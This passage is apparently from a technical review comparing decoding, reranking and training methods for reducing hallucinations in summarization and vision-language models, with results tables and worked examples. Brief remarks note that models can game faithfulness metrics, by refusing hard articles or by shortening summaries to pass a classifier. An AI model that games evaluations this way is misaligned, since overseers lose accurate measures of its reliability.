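Later comparisons disagree about how much OPERA helps LLaVA-1.5, partly because they report different results for ordinary decoding. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (2026) gives 52.8% for ordinary decoding and 44.6% for OPERA, an improvement of 8.2 percentage points. However, its OPERA figures are identical to the original ones, so they may not come from a new run. Measured against the original greedy baseline of 45.0%, the improvement is only 0.4 points.

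Wu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Generate, but Verify*, reran OPERA on AMBER, another captioning benchmark, where it had a modest benefit. The share of responses with a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 32.0%, while coverage of the objects in the picture slipped from 51.0% to 49.6%. On MM-Vet, a broader test of vision-language skills, *ONLY* (2025) reports scores of 32.0 for OPERA and 26.1 for regular decoding.

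Yes-or-no questions are a poor test of the penalty. A single-token answer has no earlier text to over-trust, and *Through the Magnifying Glass* (2025) points out that OPERA is equivalent to plain beam search in that case. On one set of yes-or-no questions, *Enhancing Visual Reliance in Text Generation* (2025) reports an accuracy of 84.8% with OPERA and 85.5% without it.

OPERA also takes longer and uses more memory than ordinary decoding. The causal-gating paper measured 436 milliseconds per decoding step, against 61 for ordinary decoding, and 1.5 times the memory. Huang, Dong and colleagues called OPERA "nearly free" because it needs no extra training or data.

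The same paper questions whether attention is evidence of support. A word's contribution to a prediction depends on both its attention weight and the content that the weight multiplies, which can be irrelevant or even count against the prediction. Attention weights also have to sum to one, so the image's share can rise just because the text's share fell. *KVSmooth* (2026) adds that methods like OPERA suppress heavily attended tokens without explaining why those tokens cause hallucinations.

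Replacing the penalty with random numbers of a similar size would be a useful control. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did this for three relatives of context-aware decoding that subtract the predictions of a deliberately impaired run. Random noise worked at least as well as the real correction, and most of the captioning gains came from an accompanying rule that made sampling behave more like greedy search. They didn't test OPERA, which already uses beam search, so the explanation for the captioning gains may not apply to it, but the LLaVA-1.5 results still make the control worth running.

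Attention weights can be useful without hand-made rules. *Lookback Lens* (2024) trains a small classifier on attention weights alone, using 1,000 to 2,000 labelled examples. The classifier chooses among eight sampled continuations at a time, so it can't help if all eight are wrong. It transferred to other tasks and even to other models, unlike PINOCCHIO's thresholds.

### When the signal is wrong

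All of these signals are sometimes wrong, and the consequences differ between a ban and a finite penalty. Suppose a check flags a token with probability 0.90, and the best alternative has probability 0.02, a gap of 3.8 in log-probability. A penalty of 2 leaves the token in place whether or not the flag is correct. A ban removes it, which helps if the token is an invented amount. But if it is a correct city flagged by mistake, the ban forces the decoder to write something 45 times less probable, perhaps the wrong city.

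The tolerance that protects correct words from false alarms also protects errors the model is confident in. I expect a ban to be worthwhile only where the signal is reliable on tokens the model is sure of and a good alternative exists. Neither approach has any effect on an invented word that the signal misses.

False alarms also add up over a text. If a check wrongly rejects 2% of supported tokens, and the mistakes are independent, about a third of 20-token summaries will have at least one supported token banned. PINOCCHIO's ratings are in line with this. When it produced a summary, annotators rated that summary more consistent than BART's in 24% of XSum cases and 44% of scientific ones, but less consistent in 13% and 16%, respectively.

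Banning harmless words particularly hurts fluency. Wu and colleagues train a vision-language model to mark its own unsupported phrases, and their decoder backs up and tries again when the probability of such a mark gets too high. On the second attempt, they sample at a higher temperature rather than ban the rejected tokens, because a ban often rules out "a" or "the" and makes the text clumsy. OPERA does ban the earlier choice when it rolls back, and that choice may well be "The" after a full stop.

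A decoder that backtracks without banning tokens still faces the trade-off, because it needs a threshold for when to backtrack. When Wu and colleagues made their threshold ten times stricter on LLaVA-1.5, the share of AMBER responses with a hallucination fell from 30.4% to 10.2%, but coverage of the objects in the picture also fell, from 52.2% to 26.9%.

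## Scores from a separate entailment model

Most of the penalties so far depend on the summarizer's own probabilities or attention weights, so they can miss mistakes that the summarizer assigns a high probability. An entailment model, a separate classifier that predicts whether a text follows from a source, can catch some of these. In the Brian Graham summary, a good entailment model should give "on loan" a low score even if BART gave the phrase a probability near 1, because the article describes a free transfer.

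A separate entailment model takes extra computation and makes mistakes of its own. Most entailment models are also trained on complete sentences, but during beam search they have to score unfinished ones.

### Reranking finished summaries

Reranking avoids the timing problem because the entailment model scores only finished summaries. But according to Wan and colleagues, when Falke and colleagues reranked summaries with entailment models in 2019, even the best model increased the number of unfaithful summaries ranked first by 3%. Falke and colleagues blamed the change of domain and the models' reliance on shortcuts such as word overlap.

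Wan and colleagues instead combined four automatic measures of faithfulness, including FactCC and DAE, and set their weights by regression on human judgements. Ranking by just one measure tended to improve that measure and worsen the others. With BART and a beam of ten on XSum, reranking cut the DAE error rate from 63.5% to 51.5%. Human ratings are a better guide, because DAE is one of the measures used for reranking. In the table, the ratings cover 200 XSum articles and ROUGE-L covers the test set.

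| Decoding | No factual error | Major error | Informativeness | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 45.0% | 43.0% | 3.0 | 36.2 |
| Beam search | 43.5% | 44.5% | 1.8 | 37.1 |
| Beam search, reranked | 49.5% | 36.5% | 1.0 | 36.4 |
| Beam search with lookahead | 56.5% | 31.5% | 17.7 | 35.3 |

Annotators picked the most and least informative of five summaries, and the informativeness score is the percentage of "most" votes minus the percentage of "least" votes.

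Reranking raised the share of error-free summaries by six points, which could easily be chance with 200 articles. The 13-point gain from lookahead is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is probably real.

### Completing each candidate before scoring it

Lookahead applies the judge during the search, to a completed summary for each candidate token. The decoder ranks the candidate by

$$f(y_t)=\log p(y_{1:t}\mid x)+w\,\max_{\tilde y}h(\tilde y,x)$$

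where $\tilde y$ ranges over the completed summaries, $h$ is the judge's score and $w$ is its weight. Wan and colleagues complete each candidate by greedy search, so there is only one $\tilde y$. Their $h$ isn't strictly an entailment model. It measures how closely the words of the summary match words in the article, which is quick to compute.

Annotators found the lookahead summaries the most informative of the five kinds, although their ROUGE-L was the lowest of the four in the table. The same happened on CNN/Daily Mail, where lookahead scored 31.0 for informativeness and ordinary beam search scored 8.5. So a fall in ROUGE doesn't have to mean worse content. The summaries became about 7% less abstractive in relative terms and the share without errors rose by 30%, but nobody rated their fluency.

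Sridhar and Visser use a true entailment model. Their decoder completes twice as many candidates as there are beams and combines two probabilities for each:

$$P_{\text{weighted}}=(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{model}}+\alpha\,P_{\text{entail}}$$

The method adds the entailment score to the beam's running score. It starts scoring only once a prefix has a minimum number of words, because very short prefixes tend to lead to the same completion. For a similar reason, it steers the summarizer's attention towards the parts of the article that relate to the prefix. The published pseudocode swaps the two weights relative to the formula. The formula fits the paper's examples better, since the usual error about Venus Williams appears in every beam at $\alpha=0$.

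The evidence for this version is weak. Four annotators rated summaries of 50 articles for faithfulness on a five-point scale, giving this version an average of 3.48 and beam search 3.37. On CNN/Daily Mail, most automatic measures got worse, with FactCC falling from 0.352 to about 0.22. Sridhar and Visser suspect that the measures favour the baselines' more extractive summaries. They may be right, but a difference of 0.11 in a small study does little to offset those results.

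Lookahead is also slow. Wan and colleagues report that it takes 3.00 seconds per summary, compared with 0.77 for reranking and 0.39 for greedy search. Harary and colleagues add that a low score doesn't show where the error is. After "The university has been awarded", the summarizer might fill in "£3.5m" and get a low score, so the decoder drops the prefix, even though the prefix contains no error yet and could have continued with "funding".

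### Judging an unfinished prefix

PrefixNLI, by Harary and colleagues, scores the prefix itself. They define a prefix as entailed if some sensible completion of it would give a text that the source entails. If the article mentions a grant but no amount, "The university has been awarded" is entailed, because "funding" could come next. "The university has been awarded £3.5m" is not, and neither is any longer text that begins with it.

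The training examples are prefixes of summaries that contain a known error. Prefixes that stop before the first unsupported phrase count as entailed, and prefixes that contain all of it count as not entailed. Prefixes that end partway through the phrase are left out, because the data don't show where within it the error begins. A decoder must still pass through such prefixes, for example when it has written "£3" but not yet ".5m", so the entailment model gets no direct training on some of the prefixes that matter most.

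The entailment model, MiniTruePrefixes, is a LLaMA model with one billion parameters. Harary and colleagues trained it first on whole texts and then on prefixes, updating only the last layer in the second stage. Some of the training examples come from TrueTeacher, a set of machine-written summaries labeled for consistency, in which GPT-4 marked the first unsupported phrase. GPT-4 also wrote new summaries with one subtle error each, such as a wrong date, an inference the document doesn't state or an overly broad generalization.

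### One step with $\lambda=5$

Let $p$ be the judge's entailment probability for the prefix with a candidate token attached. If $p$ is below 0.5, the decoder changes the token's logit $\ell$ to

$$\ell+\lambda\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The logarithm is negative, so this is a penalty. It divides the token's weight relative to unpenalized tokens by $\bigl((1-p)/p\bigr)^{\lambda}$. At $p=0.2$ and $\lambda=5$, the divisor is $4^5=1024$.

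Here is the Manchester example again, with invented probabilities for the token after "has been awarded". The last column rescales the three weights to sum to one.

| Next token | Summarizer's probability | Entailment probability | Change in logit | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "£3.5m" | 0.30 | 0.20 | −6.93 | 0.6% |
| "£1.3m" | 0.25 | 0.25 | −5.49 | 2.0% |
| "funding" | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0 | 97.4% |

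The penalty grows quickly as $p$ falls. It is only 1.0 for a doubtful token with $p=0.45$, but 11.0 at $p=0.1$, which is almost enough to exclude the token.

The decoder considers only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 0.9 and a maximum of 20 for the LLaMA models. If "funding" isn't among them, the decoder can't choose it, even with the penalty.

If the decoder converts the adjusted logits back into probabilities that sum to one, a penalty that is the same for every candidate cancels out. Once "£3.5m" is in the prefix, every continuation is unsupported and may get much the same penalty, so the faulty prefix could stay in the beam with little further reduction in its score. The judge then has to detect the error when it first appears.

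### Results on news summaries

Harary and colleagues tested the method on 2,500 articles each from XSum and CNN/Daily Mail, with a beam size of three and no fine-tuning of the summarizers. GPT-4.1 rated consistency from 1 to 5 on 1,000 of the articles. The table shows the XSum results, and its MiniCheck column gives the average percentage of supported sentences in a summary.

| LLaMA model and decoding | MiniCheck | GPT-4.1 | MAUVE | ROUGE-L | Seconds per summary |
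|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, plain | 66.7 | 2.53 | 91.4 | 14.4 | 1.74 |
| 1B, lookahead | 70.9 | 3.03 | 89.4 | 12.8 | 114.1 |
| 1B, PrefixNLI | 74.8 | 3.13 | 89.6 | 13.6 | 4.84 |
| 3B, plain | 76.2 | 3.34 | 91.6 | 14.3 | 3.10 |
| 3B, PrefixNLI | 82.4 | 3.59 | 91.2 | 14.1 | 5.43 |
| 8B, plain | 81.5 | 3.63 | 91.3 | 14.9 | 5.30 |
| 8B, PrefixNLI | 87.0 | 3.84 | 91.3 | 14.5 | 7.23 |

The gains shrank from 8.1 points for the smallest model to 5.5 for the largest, but the larger models had fewer errors to begin with. The penalty removed 24% to 30% of the unsupported sentences at every size. With OLMo-7B, from another model family, it removed only about 16%. MAUVE, the only measure of fluency here, was unchanged for the 8B model and fell by 1.8 points for the 1B model.

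GPT-4.1's ratings rose too, which is reassuring because Harary and colleagues had tuned the penalty to improve MiniCheck scores. Context-aware decoding reached 70.1 on MiniCheck with the 1B model, but they ran it with sampling, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

PrefixNLI takes 1.4 to 2.9 times as long as plain decoding, and lookahead takes about 26 times as long as PrefixNLI. The entailment model can cache its computation for the article and the prefix, so each candidate adds only one token to process. The relative overhead shrinks as the summarizer grows, because the entailment model stays the same size. By the paper's formula, checking six candidates per step multiplies the arithmetic by about seven for a 1B summarizer but would add only about 11% for a 70B one.

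A 3B model with the judge roughly matches the plain 8B model on XSum in both faithfulness and speed, and uses half the memory. On CNN/Daily Mail it scores 85.8 on MiniCheck, compared with 87.9 for the 8B model.

### Why rewarding supported tokens damaged the text

The log-odds in the formula are positive when $p$ is above 0.5, so the simplest version of the rule would reward supported tokens as well as penalize unsupported ones. Harary and colleagues tried this first, but the summaries became visibly worse and ROUGE fell because the rewards interfered with the summarizer's ability to write good text.

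That interference is strong. Suppose two continuations are both fine, and the judge scores one 0.95 and the other 0.99. With $\lambda=5$, the rewards are 14.7 and 23.0. The difference of 8.3 multiplies the second continuation's probability relative to the first by nearly 4,000. Such a small difference in the judge's scores would override almost any difference in the summarizer's own probabilities, including those that favor grammatical text.

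The final rule leaves tokens alone at 0.5 and above. Harary and colleagues chose this threshold on 500 development articles from each dataset:

| Threshold | XSum MiniCheck | XSum ROUGE-L | CNN/DM MiniCheck | CNN/DM ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72.8 | 13.6 | 78.2 | 17.0 |
| 0.3 | 74.6 | 13.6 | 79.4 | 16.9 |
| 0.5 | 76.3 | 13.6 | 80.7 | 16.9 |
| 0.6 | 74.5 | 13.7 | 77.1 | 16.8 |
| 0.7 | 60.2 | 13.0 | 69.9 | 15.8 |
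| 0.9 | 55.3 | 12.1 | 66.7 | 15.0 |
| 1.0 | 79.4 | 12.1 | 87.9 | 16.0 |

The formula explains the collapse between 0.6 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.9, the rule still applies to a token with $p=0.89$, whose log-odds are positive, so the token gains 10.5. A token with $p=0.95$ is above the threshold and gains nothing. The decoder therefore prefers moderately supported words to well-supported ones. At 1.0 the rule applies to every token and again favors better-supported words, and faithfulness is the highest in the table.

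The unrestricted rule made the summaries more faithful by this measure, but Harary and colleagues rejected it because it lowered ROUGE-L and visibly damaged the text.

### A weak judge that still helps

Harary and colleagues measure the judge by its F1 on unsupported prefixes, which combines the share of these prefixes it flags with the share of its flags that are correct. The judge scored 78.1 on prefixes from SummEdits, where a language model had made small changes to correct summaries. On RAGTruth, whose hallucinations occurred naturally, it scored only 47.6, and MiniCheck's smaller version scored 33.3.

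The paper also gives the F1 on supported RAGTruth prefixes (95.0) and the number of prefixes of each kind. These figures are enough to calculate that the judge catches about 53% of the unsupported prefixes and wrongly flags about 6% of the supported ones. Since supported prefixes are twelve times as common, more than half of the prefixes it flags are in fact supported.

It's surprising that an entailment model helps at all when it can misjudge unfinished summaries. One likely reason is that the decoder compares candidates with one another. If the model wrongly scores a prefix as unsupported, it may give all the continuations similar scores, which hardly changes their order.

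A poor enough judge can make the results worse, however. When Harary and colleagues used the version they had trained only on complete texts, the 8B model's MiniCheck score on XSum was 79.7, compared with 81.5 for plain decoding. The same judge still improved the 1B and 3B models.

The judge's errors also tend to favour text that is worded like the source. In a manual check, ten of 30 missed errors involved prefixes that superficially resembled the source. Of 30 false alarms, 13 involved text that follows from the source by inference, and four involved paraphrases. Such a judge will tend to push a summary towards the article's own wording. Harary and colleagues don't report how much the summaries copy, so some of the gain in faithfulness may come from copying.

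One of their own examples of success illustrates the problem with inference. The article says that the footballer Lenny Pidgeley "had been playing" for Leatherhead and could make his debut for Forest Green on Friday. The plain summary says he currently plays for Forest Green. They count this as a hallucination, although the article clearly implies that he has joined the club. The penalized summary calls him a "Leatherhead player", which is out of date, and leaves out the move.

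### How much leading models still add

The LLaMA models in these tests are small. Larger models also add unsupported content, although the rate depends heavily on who measures it. Vectara, a company that ranks models by how often their summaries contain such content, switched to a harder set of articles for recent systems. Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026) gives Vectara's March 2026 rates as 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026) reports that, as of May, Vectara had not yet added several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

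Vectara counts only the articles that a model summarizes, so a model can lower its hallucination rate by refusing difficult ones. The grader is a classifier, so its errors also affect the rate. If 5% of a model's summaries had an error, and the grader caught 80% of those but wrongly flagged 6% of the rest, the published rate would be 9.7%. Vectara's own paper, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), acknowledges that trained detectors and language models still struggle to identify hallucinations. A different grader also gives different results. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

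Judges are improving. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter judge that outperformed GPT-5.2 and o3, two of OpenAI's large models, on average across 12 tasks. XSum-style summaries remain difficult even for large models, with o3 scoring 77.2 out of 100 and GPT-4o 74.9. FaithLens judges complete claims and writes an explanation, so it suits reranking better than checking every token.

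In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one human annotator also found unsupported content when scoring 51 pairs of clinical-trial summaries by three language models. Scores ran from 1 to 3, where 3 is fully faithful. Unsupported claims were the main failure, averaging 1.55, while the models handled statistics fairly well, averaging 2.73.

### What users of closed models can do

PrefixNLI changes logits at every step, which companies that offer their models only through an interface generally don't let customers do. The companies themselves could add the penalty, as could anyone who runs an open model.

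There seems to be no survey of how many deployed summarizers still use beam search. At least some current research does not use it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses greedy decoding for one-sentence summaries from open models and a temperature of 0 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. PrefixNLI's penalty would still affect greedy decoding, because it differs between candidate tokens.

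Selection after generation needs neither logits nor a beam. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, have a model write several summaries and then split them into sentences. A program scores each sentence for relevance and for support from the source, then looks for the best set within a sentence limit $B$:

$$\max_{A}\;\sum_{i\in A}u_i-\alpha\sum_{i<j,\;i,j\in A}R_{ij},\qquad |A|\le B$$

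Here $u_i$ is a weighted sum of the two scores for sentence $i$, and $R_{ij}$ measures how much sentences $i$ and $j$ repeat each other. The main version replaces the subtraction with a determinant that also favours good, varied sentences. The program puts the chosen sentences in the order of the source passages they most resemble, without rewriting them.

With Llama-3-8B on CNN/Daily Mail, the MiniCheck score rose from 76.0 to 87.6, but ROUGE-1 dropped from 39.0 to 26.4. Annotators still preferred the selected summary in 61 of 100 blind comparisons, half with BART and half with Llama, and the direct one in 26. They rated the selected summary higher for consistency (4.47 against 4.03) and, by larger margins, for relevance, clarity and conciseness. Its coherence was slightly lower (4.36 against 4.42), as one might expect of a text assembled from several others. Only one person judged each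 pair, so agreement between annotators can't be measured.

The method can't remove an error that every candidate shares or add a fact that they all omit. For a one-sentence summary, it amounts to reranking.

### Training instead of decoding

Training the summarizer can reproduce some of the judge's effect without running the judge during decoding. Wan and colleagues trained a new BART model on the human references and the summaries produced by lookahead. With greedy search, this model took 0.49 seconds per summary instead of 3.00 and kept a little over half of lookahead's reduction in DAE errors. Repeating the process five times with reranked summaries lowered the DAE error rate from 65.4% for ordinary greedy search to 45.9%, but it also lowered ROUGE-L from 36.2 to 33.6.

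In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The better text was a reference summary, and the worse one was a copy in which a language model had inserted errors. They tested four sizes of Qwen2.5, using GPT-4o to judge what share of each summary's statements the source supported and to rate the summary's fluency from 1 to 5.

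| Model size | Faithfulness: original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Preference training | Fluency: original | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 3.92 | 3.91 |
| 1.5B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 4.45 | 4.44 |
| 3B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4.68 | 4.71 |
| 7B | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 4.73 | 4.85 |

Fluency didn't drop at any model size. But for the 3B and 7B models, preference training produced summaries no more faithful than ordinary fine-tuning on the reference summaries did, so the extra work of inserting errors brought no measurable gain.

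The kind of inserted error mattered for the smallest model. Swapping names and other facts gave a faithfulness score of 0.71, below the score for ordinary fine-tuning. Adding a small amount of ungrounded material to the swaps raised the score to 0.77, while adding a large amount left it at 0.71. Lakara and colleagues suggest that when the worse text differs too much from the better one, the model learns to imitate the better text's style instead of its faithfulness.

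## Why fluency suffers, and how to measure the loss

A summarizer learns grammar and content from the same training signal. When it gives a phrase a low probability, the phrase may be ungrammatical, or just one that journalists rarely write. A penalty moves the search towards less probable text, so it can damage the grammar, change the content, or both.

There is a limit to how far it moves. Write $L(y)$ for a summary's log-probability, $y_0$ for the most probable summary and $y_\lambda$ for the winner under penalty weight $\lambda$. Since $y_\lambda$ beats $y_0$ once the penalty applies,

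$$0\le L(y_0)-L(y_\lambda)\le\lambda\,\bigl[R(y_0)-R(y_\lambda)\bigr]$$

If $\lambda=5$ and the penalty falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the new summary is at most $e^{2}\approx7.4$ times less probable than the old one. A larger $\lambda$ raises this limit and allows stranger text. The limit assumes an exact search. Beam search can exceed it, because it may have dropped the good alternatives before the penalty took effect.

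Steering a pretrained model away from its likeliest output does not always reduce fluency, although King and colleagues argue that it must. In the Manchester example, the penalized summary was that details of the new centre "have been revealed". BART's beam didn't contain this sentence, but it is good English.

### Where the awkward sentences come from

The Manchester summary reads well because the search abandoned "has been awarded" altogether. If the decoder had kept those words and then found every amount blocked, it would have had to finish the sentence without the amount it needed, and might have produced "has been awarded to help fund a new centre". Bans and token-level penalties are the most prone to this fault because they act at the invented word itself. PINOCCHIO's "17-year-old teenager", charged "after a teenager was treated in hospital", looks like an example. Reranking mostly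 avoids the problem because ordinary beam search has already completed every candidate.

PMI has a different weakness in that it favours words distinctive of the article even when they don't fit the grammar, as in "has been awarded Manchester".

Entropy penalties favour stock sentences, such as the generic captions in Xiao and Wang's tests. These captions are grammatical, so a fluency rating would not reflect most of the loss in quality.

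False alarms remove correct details, which is the main risk with a rejection penalty. The sentence can stay grammatical but become vaguer, like the one about "a rare blood disorder".

Entailment models also flag some supported text as unsupported, especially paraphrases, so penalizing what they flag favours copying. Some of the PrefixNLI summaries that Harary and colleagues publish are clipped like headlines. One about a rowing regatta begins "GB boat crew ahead after first 500 meters" and continues "Romanians win, British eight hold off Netherlands challenge". The unpenalized summary used full sentences, but it put Britain second behind the Netherlands in a race that Romania won. The published examples are too few to show how common this style is.

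### Four different losses

When a paper reports a small drop in quality, it could mean a loss of any of these:

- Fluency, meaning how grammatical and natural the text is.
- Information, meaning how many of the article's important facts the summary still contains.
- Similarity to the reference, which is what ROUGE measures.
- Original wording, meaning how much of the text is more than copied phrases.

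Fluency can improve while relevance gets worse. For an article about a university strike, BART wrote that staff would strike "in a row over pay, in a dispute" that might escalate. An annotator for King and colleagues gave this summary 3 out of 5 for fluency because of the repeated "in a", and 5 for relevance. PINOCCHIO's summary got 5 for fluency but only 3 for relevance. It described the pay offer as "improved" and left out that the rise was only 1.1%.

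Across all XSum summaries, PINOCCHIO left relevance unchanged at 4.89. On the scientific concepts, relevance fell from 4.93 to 4.82, partly because the entropy filter sometimes deleted the sentence that defined the concept.

The largest loss can be in how much the model rephrases the source instead of copying it. When Yang and colleagues applied context-aware decoding to Llama-3.1-8B, the share of dialogue replies that a judge model rated faithful rose from 92.2% to 93.3%, but the score for using the passage without copying it fell from 34.2 to 23.8.

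### What ROUGE, MAUVE and perplexity miss

ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so a summary with its words reversed gets the same score as the original. Versions of ROUGE that use longer word sequences are sensitive to order, but they still only count matches with the reference.

XSum's reference summaries are fluent but mostly unsupported by their articles. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, had three people rate each of 100 XSum references. Of the ratings for comprehensibility, 99.3% were positive, compared with only 23.6% of those for support from the article. A summarizer that stops inventing details will therefore match these references less, however fluent its output is. With the 1B LLaMA model, the PrefixNLI penalty lowered ROUGE-L from 14.4 to 13.6 on XSum but raised it from 18.9 to 19.8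 on CNN/Daily Mail, where the references are more faithful.

King and colleagues looked at the cases where BART's ROUGE-L exceeded PINOCCHIO's by the most. Most of BART's summaries in these cases followed a stock XSum pattern. One pattern, in which police name a person who has died, matched 47 references in the training and validation data. BART used it four times on the test set, and none of the four was fully consistent with its article. Another high-scoring output was "All pictures are copyrighted", stray web-page text that appeared in 44 references.

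MAUVE compares whole collections of text, so it can't identify individual awkward summaries. It also seems insensitive here. Harary and colleagues tested eight combinations of LLaMA model and decoding method on CNN/Daily Mail, and all scored between 79.1 and 79.6. Since MAUVE barely separates a 1B model from an 8B one, it probably won't detect a few clumsy clauses.

Perplexity is the exponential of a text's average surprisal per token:

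$$\mathrm{PPL}(y)=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Bigr)$$

A penalty will usually worsen perplexity computed from the summarizer's own probabilities, whether or not the grammar gets worse, because it moves the search to less probable text. Perplexity under a separate language model is a fairer measure, but rare names raise it and stock phrases lower it, so a stock phrase like "there is no image here to provide a caption for" could score very well.

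Human ratings are the best evidence available, but they cluster near the top of the scale. BART's average fluency on XSum was 4.79 out of 5, and Roit and colleagues' raters found every system's summaries comprehensible at least 96% of the time. Raters also disagree. In King and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators gave the same fluency score to 89% of the XSum examples they shared, but to only 69% of the scientific ones.

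### Faithfulness gained by copying

Factual errors become more frequent as summary sentences depart further from the source, as *FEQA* (2020) notes. A method can therefore look more faithful just by copying more. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) propose a control for this. They sorted the training examples by how many of the reference's words occur in the source, divided them into four groups and trained a separate BART model on each, with no special method for avoiding errors.

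On Gigaword headlines, the model trained on the least extractive group took 50.3% of its words from the source, and annotators judged 71.8% of its output faithful. For the most extractive group, the figures were 86.9% and 89.2%. The results for the four models form a curve that shows how much faithfulness copying alone can achieve, and a better method should lie above it. The last column of the table gives estimates from this curve, using straight lines between the four points.

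| System | Words from the source | Judged faithful | Curve at the same level of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, all training data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Training only on tokens that DAE accepts | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

The selector takes the outputs of the four models and picks the most abstractive one that a retrained FactCC accepts. It is the only system in the table that lies above the curve, though its lead of 2.5 points could be chance with only 200 articles.

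Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the gains from the two earlier training methods come mostly from copying. Their figures support only the narrower claim that neither method consistently beats the simple control. The DAE-based method is below the control's curve on Gigaword but above it on WikiHow. On Gigaword, moving along the curve from 76.1% to 79.6% copying raises faithfulness by about 0.6 points, but loss truncation raised it by 3.8. Ordinary BART was well below the curve, and most of loss truncation's gain came from closing that gap.

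Using human judgements to pick the most abstractive faithful output from the four models gave 98.0% faithfulness, with only 63.6% of the words coming from the source. The candidates often included a headline that was both faithful and original, and the hard part was recognizing it.

Nobody has placed the decoding penalties on such a curve. Copying is an unlikely explanation for the rejection penalty, since the share of novel word pairs rose with the penalty's weight. It is more plausible for entailment penalties, because scores from an entailment model, FactCC and DAE all tended to rise with copying in Ladhak and colleagues' tests.

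### Consistency at the price of detail

Roit and colleagues trained a summarizer by reinforcement learning, using an entailment classifier's score for each complete summary as the reward:

$$(1-\alpha)\log P(\text{entailed}\mid x,y)+\alpha\log\frac{p_{\text{original}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}$$

The second term keeps the new model close to the original, much as log-probability limits the effect of a decoding penalty. A smaller $\alpha$ gives the classifier more influence. The table shows the results on XSum with an 11-billion-parameter T5 model. The human ratings cover 100 articles. The two reinforcement-learning versions also used different sampling temperatures.

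| Training | Supported, classifier | Supported, people | Salient | Comprehensible | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 99.0% | 21.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha=0.2$ | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 98.0% | 20.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha=0.1$ | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 98.7% | 17.7 |

The summaries got 18% shorter with the smaller $\alpha$. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases from the $\alpha=0.2$ version where the classifier's verdict changed during training. In 27, the model had dropped a detail such as a place, a time or a cause. In 13, it had replaced something specific with something broader, for example by saying that astronauts "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida".

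The raters still found the summaries more salient. Both results can be right, because a short summary can contain the main point and little else. Model size also mattered. A version with 220 million parameters learned to pass the classifier by writing summaries about half as long as the references.

### How far automatic judges agree with people

King and colleagues compared two automatic measures of consistency, FactCC and *FEQA*, with their own annotators' judgments on XSum. FEQA generates questions from the summary and checks whether the source gives the same answers. They report Kendall's tau, which ranges from −1 (opposite rankings) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (complete agreement). It was −0.02 for FactCC and 0.23 for FEQA. When annotators preferred one of two summaries, FactCC agreed with them 52.8% of the time and FEQA 58.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. The FactCC gains that Cao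 and colleagues report on XSum are therefore weak evidence without the human comparison.

Newer judges are better but still score poorly on XSum. Si and colleagues tested them using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims. GPT-5.2 averaged 86.1 over 12 tasks but scored 72.7 on XSum-style summaries. GPT-4.1 and the 7B version of MiniCheck, which Harary and colleagues used to grade their XSum summaries, averaged 83.0 and 80.7 but scored 73.6 and 72.7 on XSum-style summaries. The labels may be part of the difficulty. Si and colleagues used a cleaned benchmark because earlier researchers had found 9.1% of the original examples ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled.

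### Grading with the measure that steers

A judge's mistakes do more harm when the same judge both guides the decoder and evaluates its output. Suppose 30 of 100 summaries contain an error and the judge can detect 24 of them. A penalty based on this judge removes 20 of the 24 and none of the other six. The judge's error count falls by 83%, from 24 to four, but the true count falls by only 67%, from 30 to ten. The judge can't detect six of the remaining ten errors.

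Roit and colleagues saw something similar. Their classifier labeled 94.7% of the final summaries as supported, but people rated only 56.6% as supported. By majority vote, 39 of the 100 rated summaries were unsupported. In 28 of these, the error was a small addition such as a name, a number or a job title, and the classifier had labeled most of those 28 as supported.

The classifier distorted the gains less than the absolute scores. At $\alpha=0.1$ it showed an improvement of 30.7 points, and human judgments showed 29.3, but at $\alpha=0.2$ the figures were 19.2 and 11.7. A measure used to steer the search can therefore correctly show that a method helps but be a poor guide to how much.

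Harary and colleagues had GPT-4 mark errors and write examples to train their entailment model, then had GPT-4.1 grade the results. The two GPT models may well share blind spots, so using a judge with a different name doesn't guarantee independence.

### What each study measured

The rows below cover different tasks and scales, so the sizes of the changes aren't comparable.

| Method | Signal | Faithfulness | Fluency | Fluency measured? |
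|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection penalty, Cao and colleagues | Learned rejection class | DAE: 34.6% → 43.4% | – | No |
| Uncertainty-aware search, Xiao and Wang | Disagreement among five models | Rated faithful: 79% → 84% | Rated fluent: 92% → 83% | Yes, by people |
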